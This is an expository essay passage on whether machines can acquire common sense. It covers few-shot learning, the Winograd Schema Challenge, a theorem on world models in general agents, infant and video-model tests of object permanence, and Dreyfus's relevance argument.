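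Like Landgrebe and Smith, Davis complains in the same magazine article that deep learning needs enormous datasets. By contrast, he says, a child who sees an iguana for the first time can infer at once that it was born small and will eventually die. Learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples is called *few-shot learning*. The child can do this because she already knows a lot about animals, and advocates of learning from data think a language model can acquire similar background knowledge.

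This view relies on *pretraining*, a long first stage in which the network learns to predict text on all kinds of subjects. Afterwards, a user can put a few examples of a new task into the prompt, the text the model continues, without changing the model's weights. On this account, the examples only help the model select among things it has already learned.

Suppose a prompt labels "nail" and "coin" as A, labels "cork" and "leaf" as B, and asks about "candle". At least three rules fit the four examples: A is for metal things, A is for things that sink in water, or A is for words containing the letter n. The candle is a B under the first two rules and an A under the third. Metal and floating come up often in a pretrained model's training text, and little in that text makes a rule about the letter n likely. If the user adds "pebble" as another A, only the rule about sinking still fits.

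A classifier trained from scratch on the same five words has only strings of letters, with no concept of sinking to select. It might learn that words ending in e, l or n are A, a rule that fits all five examples but misclassifies "candle". The two learners differ in *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of examples a model needs. If it leaves a model with 1,024 equally plausible ways of dividing things into two groups, and each example rules out half of those remaining, ten examples leave exactly one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner with no preferences and a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings to consider. Ten examples fix the labels of ten words and leave 2⁹⁹⁰ possibilities, so the learner has learned nothing about the other 990 words. Real classifiers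 always have some inductive bias, such as a tendency to treat similar inputs alike, but similar spelling is a poor way to predict whether the things that words name will float.

A pretrained model can learn a task from a few examples only because most of its learning happened earlier, in pretraining, on far more text than any child hears. If a task requires a distinction that the model did not learn in pretraining, the model may be able to build it by combining others, but otherwise the examples have no suitable distinction to select.

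### The trophy and the suitcase

For several years researchers thought they had a test that a program could pass only with background knowledge. Hector Levesque proposed this test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010 and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The most famous item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

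A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences like this, identical except for a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. Because of the pairing, a simple trick such as always choosing the nearest noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meaning of single words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" does not qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast does not qualify either, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without such clues, the trophy sentence seemed to require knowing that an object won't go into a container if the object is too big or the container too small.

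Systems that used hand-encoded knowledge did badly on the test. Six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others used hand-encoded knowledge, but only the knowledge that the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new examples. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program that could solve 84.2% of 285 sentences if people prepared the sentences and the relevant knowledge by hand. When an automatic parser prepared the sentences, the program solved fewer than half.

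A language model can take the test by comparing two probabilities. A tester replaces "it" with "the trophy" in one copy of the sentence and with "the suitcase" in another. The model's answer is the version to which it assigns a higher probability. Kocijan and colleagues collected scores on a standard set of 273 sentences, where guessing gets about 50% right.

| Method | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
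| Hand-written rules with knowledge from web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Neural networks without a pretrained language model | 2017–2019 | 52.8–62.4% |
| GPT-2, a language model, with no extra training for the task | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, a language model, with extra training on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, a later model, with extra training on a large set of similar problems | 2019 | 90.1% |
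| GPT-3, a much larger language model, with no extra training for the task | 2020 | 88.3% |

People scored about 92% on 143 of the schemas. The GPT-3 result is the most relevant to the prediction argument, because nobody had trained the model to resolve pronouns. However, the systems also differed in size, design and training text, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that models had beaten the test without anyone solving the problem of common sense. They include Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, and Leora Morgenstern, who helped him and Levesque develop the challenge, so they were admitting a mistake of their own. One reason the models succeeded was that some schemas were flawed. In 37 of the 273 sentences, a simple association gives the answer away, as when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. But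 these flaws can't explain much of the success. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers, and even if the model got all 37 easy sentences right, it also got 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

Leakage is harder to rule out, because most of the schemas had been on the web for years and a model may have trained on them. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments in which scores dropped significantly after researchers corrected for leakage, lax scoring and flawed items. But the models in those experiments had extra training on such problems, so the results may not apply to GPT-3.

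They also object that a right answer doesn't prove a model can use the same knowledge in other tasks. The fact that large things don't fit into small containers is equally useful for following a story, loading a van or programming a robot, but a model might be able to apply it only to pronouns. Models that chose the right noun in these tests often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. Language models have since become much better at explaining their answers, and people use a single model for stories, packing advice and computer code, so it seems less likely that the knowledge is limited to pronouns. However, an explanation produced after an answer may not describe how the model reached it.

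Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM that a vast collection of sentences turned out to contain the statistical information needed to resolve the pronouns, and that this information reflects part of common sense. That supports the reply about unwritten knowledge, at least for facts as pervasive as the one about containers. She thought the systems still could not connect ideas that are far apart in the text or absent from it.

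### A theorem about general agents

Kocijan and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine does a task the way people do. A machine can succeed on one kind of problem by many methods. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds on a sufficiently wide range of problems must have learned a model of its environment. They were responding to a long debate in which Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one.

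They describe an environment by a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities Pₛₛ′(a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that:

- the set of states is finite and the probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions;
- the agent always observes the current state, and makes the same choice whenever the history and the goal are the same.

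A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This definition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

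The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error no greater than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition probability P = 0.3 and a failure rate δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it achieves that rate on deep enough goals.

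The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a certain sticky door 30% of the time. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must press one of two buttons. Red wins if the door opens at most r times, and blue wins if it opens more than r times. When r is 2, red wins with probability 0.38, so a perfect agent presses blue. When r is 3, red wins with probability 0.65, so it presses red. An observer who sees the agent switch to red at 3 can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. The agent could switch at the right value only if its choices reflected how the door behaves. More pushes give a finer estimate, while an imperfect agent makes the estimate less exact because it may switch slightly too early or too late. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model.

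An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need such a model. To open a door on the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be usefully narrowed down from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

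Richens and colleagues think their theorem may explain why large models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. On their account, doing well on many training tasks requires a world model, which then helps with other tasks. This only partly supports the prediction argument, because the theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at a wide range of goals and does not establish that predicting text will produce one. It also proves only that information about the world is present in the agent's choices. It does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan, or could use it to notice that a rule such as the one about asthma is misleading.

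Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem is closer to the hospital case. They consider agents whose decisions don't affect the outcome, such as programs that only predict, and prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. To stay accurate however hospitals changed their use of intensive care, a program that predicts pneumonia deaths would need to represent how intensive care affects survival. The pneumonia programs did well on records from a single period of practice, so their training didn't require them to learn this effect.

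### Where the theorem applies

Richens and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of states, which excludes new kinds of thing. If the states describe only doors, machines and engineers, and a drone flies in, there is no transition probability for the drone and no goal that mentions it. An agent could therefore have a failure rate of zero and still contain no information about drones.

Choosing states detailed enough to describe anything that could happen, such as every possible arrangement of pixels in a camera image, would not avoid this problem. Those states would include images of drones, but the theorem requires the agent to succeed at goals involving them, so applying it would mean assuming from the start that the agent can deal with drones. Richens and Everitt acknowledge a similar limit, that their framework does not naturally represent changes in the set of variables.

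Even within the fixed list, the guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent's choices could be consistent with the event never happening. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that limited agents may need to learn only the more common transitions.

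*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the state they are in. It still assumes a finite set of states. The goals also still refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This matters for a system trained on text, because it observes the text but not the events behind it.

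In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition at great depth. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses by its current state and goal alone will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and obtain tighter limits on the error for the transitions that pass. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge only of parts of the world that someone has already measured.

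Richens and colleagues list the openness of real-world systems among the limits on how accurately anyone can model them. Since an agent needs an accurate model to be reliably good at long tasks, they conclude that its performance on such tasks can't be guaranteed in a domain where learning that model isn't feasible. They expect that an agent in such a domain will have to keep learning while it works.

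## The view that learning needs built-in structure or experience of acting

A language model starts with very few assumptions about the world and learns about it from what people have written. Some researchers agree that machines can learn background knowledge but doubt they can learn enough this way. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey think that children begin with part of an ontology, such as a division of the world into solid objects and agents with goals. Joshua Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and Gary Marcus want machines to start with something similar. Other critics care more about where the data come from. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, thinks machines should learn mainly from perception, especially video. Sutton and his fellow reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn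 mostly from the results of their own actions, because human data can't take them far beyond what people already know.

Someone can accept one of these claims without the other. Sutton wants agents to learn by acting, but he also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building in what people think they know. Tenenbaum and Lake build a good deal of structure into their models, and some of the best known of these never act on anything.

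Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, described two options for DARPA, the US military's research agency. A machine could learn from experience, as a child does, or by reading the Web, as a research librarian would. Gunning suggests that someone wondering whether an elephant fits through a doorway runs a quick mental simulation, using memories of seeing and moving through doors. A system that has only read about doors has no such memories, but language models have done well on the similar question about the trophy and the suitcase.

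### Why examples alone never settle a rule

In the late 1990s Tenenbaum studied a guessing game in which a computer has a rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives a few examples. People who see only 16 make all sorts of guesses. People who see 16, 8, 2 and 64 mostly settle on powers of two, though all four numbers are also even.

Tenenbaum's explanation is that even numbers would make the examples a strange coincidence. If the computer draws its examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, the probability of a particular series of n examples is

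P(examples | rule) = (1 / how many numbers fit the rule)ⁿ

Up to 100, there are six powers of two (leaving out 1) and 50 even numbers. The four examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". A learner multiplies this ratio by the odds it gave the two rules beforehand. Suppose those odds were ten to one in favor of "even numbers", because people mention even numbers more often. "Even numbers" would be slightly ahead after 16 alone, by 10 to 8.3, but "powers of two" would lead by about 480 to 1 after all four examples.

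The ratio depends on how the examples were chosen. If a player had picked the four numbers and the computer had only answered "yes" to each, both rules would predict the same answers and the ratio would be 1.

Other rules fit the examples even better:

| Rule | Numbers that fit, up to 100 | How many times as probable the four examples are as under "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 |
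| Powers of two | 6 | about 4,800 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | about 24,400 |

The examples alone favour the last rule, which doesn't generalise to any new number. People choose "powers of two" because they already have that concept and consider "powers of two except 32" far-fetched before they see any examples. That preference is an inductive bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems formalise why every learner needs one. A child who has never heard of powers of two can't choose that rule, however strongly the arithmetic favours it.

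A learner can get its preferences from earlier learning, as a language model does in pretraining. But the earlier learning also needed preferences, so some must be there from the start. Even Sutton's general methods have them, so the dispute is about how specific they must be. They might be only a tendency to treat similar inputs alike, or they might include the expectation that a solid object still exists when something hides it.

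### A new letter from one example

For several years the best-known argument for richer structure came from a study of handwritten letters, which Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015. People and programs saw one example of an unfamiliar letter and had to find the same letter, drawn by someone else, among 20 from its alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the researchers' program 3.3%. A standard neural network for images was wrong 13.5% of the time, and one designed to compare pairs of images was wrong 8.0% of the time.

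The program treated each letter as the result of someone moving a pen. Lake and colleagues built in the idea that letters consist of strokes, strokes consist of simpler movements, and strokes join in certain ways. The program learned which movements and joins are common from letters in 30 other alphabets. When it saw a new letter, it inferred how someone might have drawn it and checked whether the same movements could have produced each of the 20 candidates.

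The comparison was slightly uneven, because the program learned from recordings of the pen's movements while the networks saw only finished letters. Later networks closed much of the gap, some by using extra alphabets and artificially altered letters. The result still shows how much a program with a good built-in idea can learn from one example. This approach helps less in an open world, because a program that represents everything as pen strokes can't interpret a photograph of a dog.

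### What infants expect of hidden objects

Researchers who favour built-in structure often point to infants. According to the theory of core knowledge, children have early systems for reasoning about a few broad subjects, which Gunning lists as objects, agents, places, number, shapes and social beings. The system for objects includes three principles: an object holds together, it moves along a continuous path, and it starts to move only when something touches it. Psychologists disagree about whether these systems are separate or interact from birth.

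Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one event the screen stopped where the box should have blocked it, and in the other it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished.

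The infants looked longer at the full swing. If they had simply been bored, they would have looked at it less, because they had already been watching full swings. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there and block the screen. Critics replied that infants who haven't fully lost interest often prefer a familiar sight. Longer looking also doesn't show what an infant finds odd about an event.

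The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children gradually learn that hidden objects still exist by acting on things. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* that later experiments found signs of this knowledge at three and a half months. Infants of that age can do very little with objects, which counts against Piaget's account.

It is weaker evidence that the knowledge is innate. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, assume that a young child is awake for about ten hours a day. At that rate, an infant of three and a half months has had roughly 1,000 hours to learn that hidden things persist. Newly hatched chicks make a better test, because an experimenter can control everything they see. Researchers have reported some knowledge of objects in chicks too, but humans may not have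 evolved the same innate knowledge.

### Video models on the infant test

If a program can learn from video what infants know, without a built-in concept of an object, then innate knowledge is at least unnecessary. To test this, researchers show programs pairs of videos that differ in one physical event. In one video a ball might roll behind a screen and come out on the other side, and in the other it never reappears. The program predicts what comes next, and researchers call the difference between its prediction and what the video shows *surprise*. The program gets a pair right if the impossible video produces more surprise, so guessing scores 50%.

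*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, an early system that was given the outline of every object in every video frame and had a built-in memory that tracked each object from one frame to the next. PLATO still had to learn how objects look and behave. The researchers reported that its success depended on representing objects separately, which is what an advocate of core knowledge would expect.

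Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave their system no such help. Their model, V-JEPA, came from LeCun's group at Meta. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers that describe it. In training, the researchers hide part of each video, and a second network has to predict the encoder's description of the missing part. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Surprise is then

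surprise = ‖ predicted description of the next frames − actual description of the next frames ‖

V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two large multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text, and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did best on events involving one object, such as a disappearance or a change of shape, but no better than an untrained network on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues picked the length of video context that gave each model its best score, so the scores are somewhat inflated. They concluded that machines can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

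Scores were lower than 98% on a harder test from the same company, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which used realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which an object is out of sight. Each scene has four videos, as in the original test. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either passes straight on or bounces off. Passing straight on is possible only without the brick. A program that reacts only to how the ball moves, and ignores the rest of the scene, therefore gets half the answers wrong.

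| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, a later version | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, which predicts compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal language model | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported here | 96.4% |

Most of the models' scores are the best of several runs with different settings. Part of the drop may be due to limited memory, since V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

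The models might contain more information about what is possible than their measured surprise shows. Researchers can check by training a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers to separate possible events from impossible ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that such classifiers scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, depending on the model and the kind of event. The models contained some of this information, but far less than people have.

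### What surprise measures

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) cast doubt on the measure itself in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the gap, but in both cases V-JEPA 2's prediction error was larger on average when the ball stopped. Classifying events as impossible when the error passed a cut-off gave 80.7% accuracy for the gap and 27.1% for the platform. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the model knew that things need support.

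The error also rose when Hristov and colleagues replaced moving scenes with a single repeated frame, in which nothing happens. Most tests add up the error over a large part of the picture or a long stretch of video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell from such a total whether the impossible event or something elsewhere in the scene caused the error.

These results alone don't explain away V-JEPA's 98%, because the four-video design of IntPhys guards against a simple bias against one movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly what V-JEPA 2 predicts for an area it can't see. They hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction with two descriptions of the hidden area, one with the ball and one without. For one version of the model, which had scored 84.2% on IntPhys, the prediction was closer to the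 description with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in 0% about a quarter of a second later. This version did better with a ball that had stopped moving, at 41% on average. With a moving ball, its predictions stayed closer to the description with the ball for about a second when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in its original training.

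From the encoder's output, a classifier could still tell what was in a closed box for the three and a half seconds tested, but the predicting network hardly used this information. Xie and Alanwar then trained only that network, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes of balls going into boxes. Its predictions for a ball in a closed box went from almost always wrong to always right. This counts against the view that the concept of a lasting object has to be innate, since brief training of the right kind supplied it, at least in artificial scenes. The experiment also raises doubts about IntPhys, because the score rose to 93.3% after this training but also rose after training on scenes without boxes.

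Zhang and colleagues tried the same remedy on a much larger scale. They designed 150 kinds of scene by hand, about hidden objects and solid barriers, and generated 10,000 five-second clips of each, or about 2,080 hours in all. After training on these clips, their model came third of 14 when people compared each system's videos, and first among the four systems that work by continuing a clip. The ranking doesn't measure how often any of the videos were physically right. The designers also still had to know which facts the model lacked and choose which ones to teach, though they used examples where Lenat would have written axioms.

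### Early abilities in multimodal models

Multimodal language models have learned from far more text than any child, so they are a useful test of whether text can replace early experience. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, gave 230 models 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, roughly in the order children acquire them. To test object permanence, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives scores for people and two OpenAI models on some of the abilities.

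| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% |
| Tool use | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.0% | 69.3% | 74.9% |

The models came close to people or beat them on abilities that children acquire late, and did worst on some that children acquire early. Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped much less with most of the early ones. Larger models tended to do worse at seeing from another's viewpoint.

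Li and colleagues also changed 45 of the questions so that the wording stayed the same but the right answer was reversed. For example, in an ordinary photograph, a bridge looks narrower in the distance although its width is constant. A model that has learned to say "constant" whenever it sees such a bridge will fail if the bridge really does narrow. Almost no model did equally well on both versions. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary questions and badly on the changed ones. These models seem to have relied on a shortcut, though 45 pairs is a small sample.

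The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They also don't show that the missing knowledge has to be innate. Adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than 6%, which suggests that some of the models had learned more than they used. The scores are stronger evidence that machines don't have to master the early abilities before the late ones, since one model got 97% on tools, a late ability, and only 53% on hidden objects, an early one.

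### What had to be built in

A learner that does well with a child's data, but only when it has a particular structure, would be better evidence for building structure in. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. But V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored only 52%, and a version trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%. These scores are all close to guessing, so the test can't show whether one kind of video teaches more than another.

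Aw and colleagues had more success with a different design. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras. It was given one full frame and a tenth of the next, and had to predict the rest. The full frame shows what things look like, so the few visible patches of the next one mainly show how those things have moved. To find an object's outline, the researchers' program shifts one small patch of the object and checks which other parts of the predicted picture move with it.

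This model scored close to 100% on most parts of a short test about hands pushing, lifting and separating objects. V-JEPA 2 did as well when trained on its usual huge collection of video, but not when trained on the children's video. Hiding equal shares of both frames made the new model substantially worse on the tasks as a whole. So built-in structure helped with a child's amount of data, but the advantage disappeared with enough video. The structure was fairly limited, though. It separated appearance from movement and provided procedures for querying the network, but it did not specify what objects are or how they behave.

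| Learner | What people or evolution supplied | Experience | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, smallest training set | A network that predicts its own descriptions of hidden video | 128 hours of instructional videos, repeated until they filled 30 years | Over 70% on every kind of event in IntPhys |
| Aw and colleagues' model, one child's video | Prediction from one full frame and a few patches, plus procedures for reading out objects, depth and movement | 132 hours | About as well as the same model with 868 hours, on most tasks |
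| Infant of three and a half months | In dispute | Roughly 1,000 waking hours | Some expectation that hidden objects persist |

The hours are hard to compare. V-JEPA's 128 hours are only about 13 days of an infant's waking life, but reaching 30 years of viewing with them means repeating each hour some 2,000 times. Aw and colleagues' model did about as well after a single pass through one child's recordings, in roughly the order they were made, which is closer to how a child learns. But that child was between nine and 30 months old and already knew where to look. The physics test was also lenient. A prediction passed if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was, and the test did not cover hidden objects, because the model is given only two frames less than half a second apart.

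Aw and colleagues consider their results a challenge to strong claims about innate concepts, which seems right for the abilities they tested. But no system here has reached an infant's level of object permanence from an infant's experience. Xie and Alanwar, and Zhang and colleagues, succeeded by using scenes that people had designed to teach object permanence.

### Learning by acting

A learner that only watches depends on what others happen to do. The pneumonia programs could not learn how asthmatics fare at home, because their records covered only hospital patients. A program that itself assigned treatments at random could have learned this. Small children run harmless experiments when they drop a spoon to see what happens. In the pneumonia project, the equivalent was the randomised trial that Cooper and colleagues had rejected as unethical. The value of acting therefore depends a good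 deal on how much harm a mistake would do. A simulator lets a program make mistakes without hurting anyone, but somebody has to build it, and it will contain only what they thought to include.

LeCun's case rests more on the amount of information in perception. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second:

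16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He put the training text of a large language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get from its data, because most of what an eye receives is almost the same as a moment before, while a page of text may describe a lifetime's work. Children born blind also develop plenty of common sense, though they have touch and can act.

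Several researchers suspect that video models fall short because they learn without acting. Garrido and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact, which would fit V-JEPA's failures on solidity and collisions. They also offer more ordinary explanations, including a low frame rate and too few collisions in the training videos. Su and colleagues think children may learn physics by relating what they see to how they move. Neither team tested the idea by training the same model with and without actions.

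Some newer models do take actions as an input and predict the result of each. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one whose prediction error rose when an object in a simple simulated world jumped to another place. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two others by giving them the wrong action for what happened next. The error rose in all three, so their predictions did depend on the action. But it also rose when the researchers changed only the colours, so it was not a clean measure of physical understanding even when the models were given the action.

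The infant experiments limit how much knowledge can be attributed to acting. If infants expect hidden objects to persist before they can pick anything up, handling objects can't be the source of that expectation, although even very young infants act by moving their eyes and heads. Acting is a more promising source of later knowledge, such as what a tool does or whether a treatment works. Silver and Sutton also want agents to go on learning for years, which no fixed training set allows. Such an agent could learn about a new kind of thing after meeting it, but it would have to handle the first encounter using what it already knew.

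## The view that no finite stock of knowledge is enough

An agent that keeps learning will know more each year, but at any moment it knows only a finite amount. Several philosophers think that this amount will always fall short in an open world, wherever the knowledge came from. They give different reasons, but they all have to account for the fact that people are finite too. Either people manage with finite knowledge, in which case a machine might too, or they also rely on something other than a stock of knowledge, and these philosophers need to explain what it is.

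### Relevance

One of these arguments grew out of a technical problem that John McCarthy, who had proposed the advice taker, and Patrick Hayes noticed in 1969. A program reasoning in logic needs information about what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules, that painting a thing gives it a new colour and that moving a thing gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The obvious fix is to add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 such rules.

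Logicians found a shorter way, which is to let the program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. In classical logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so they had to develop logics in which it can. If somebody later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the program drops the assumption for that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical frame problem as more or less solved.

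McCarthy's *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and the right size for each other, and a boat that does not leak and is not chained to the bank. McCarthy argued that however long the list grows, anyone can think of another condition. A default helps here too, since the program can assume that the boat will work unless something prevents it. But if somebody reports a hole below the waterline, the program has to recognize that the hole prevents the crossing before it can drop the default. A list of every possible obstacle would be as endless as the list of conditions.

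The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought this difficulty was fatal. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that Marvin Minsky, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts to solve the problem of common sense. Dreyfus, like Bar-Hillel, thought the hard part was picking out the ones that mattered. Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, called frames. The frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. But a program has to recognise the party before it can use the frame, and to do that it has to know which features of the room are relevant. Dreyfus's argument can be set out in steps:

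1. To use what it knows, a system has to pick out the facts that are relevant to its situation.
2. Relevance depends on the situation, and almost any fact could be relevant in some situation.
3. If the system identifies its situation by means of stored descriptions, it first has to pick out the relevant description, which is the same task again.
4. So adding more descriptions will not give the system a grasp of what is relevant.

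*Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of teaching notes, illustrates the second step with a horse race. A jockey's record helps to predict the next race, and the plants beside the track do not, unless the jockey is allergic to goldenrod and goldenrod is growing there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the same view in general form, that nothing settles in advance which facts could bear on the consequences of an action. He compared the designer of a robot to Hamlet, who does not know when to stop thinking. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is. It can ignore the teapot and the temperature of the room, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too.

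Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they don't start from stored facts. A person leaving a room normally just goes out, without first identifying an object as a door, recalling that doors open, and inferring that she can leave. Following Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that a skilled person experiences a situation as calling for a response. If the response works badly, she learns to tell such situations apart more finely. What she has learned about a city then affects how its streets look to her, so she doesn't need to retrieve it.

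Dreyfus applied the same standard to machines that did without stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks's robots used their sensors instead of an internal map, but they reacted only to a fixed set of features. Pengi, a 1980s program, played a video game by treating each thing according to its role, so that a block of ice close to the player was something to kick. In both cases the designers had decided beforehand what could be relevant, so Dreyfus concluded that they had sidestepped the problem.

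The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that people overlook things too. A beginner at chess misses consequences of what is plainly on the board, so a program that considers a few facts and then stops may do no worse. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people choose a useful set of facts to consider. The beginner may miss a bishop, but he doesn't spend time thinking about the colour of his opponent's shoes. Seymour Papert of MIT was harsher, complaining in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

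Papert's complaint still holds up. The third step of the argument applies to systems that find the relevant facts by consulting explicit descriptions, which neural networks don't do. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart themselves described the alternative. In the early days of AI, Frank Rosenblatt had reasoned that intelligent behaviour would be hard to formalise, and that researchers should instead get a network to learn to discriminate patterns and respond to them. A modern language model uses weights adjusted in training to compute, from the surrounding text, how much one word influences the interpretation of another. Nobody lists the conditions under which goldenrod affects a horse race. If a prompt mentions an allergic jockey on one page and goldenrod on the next, the model can combine the two without searching through everything it has learned about plants.

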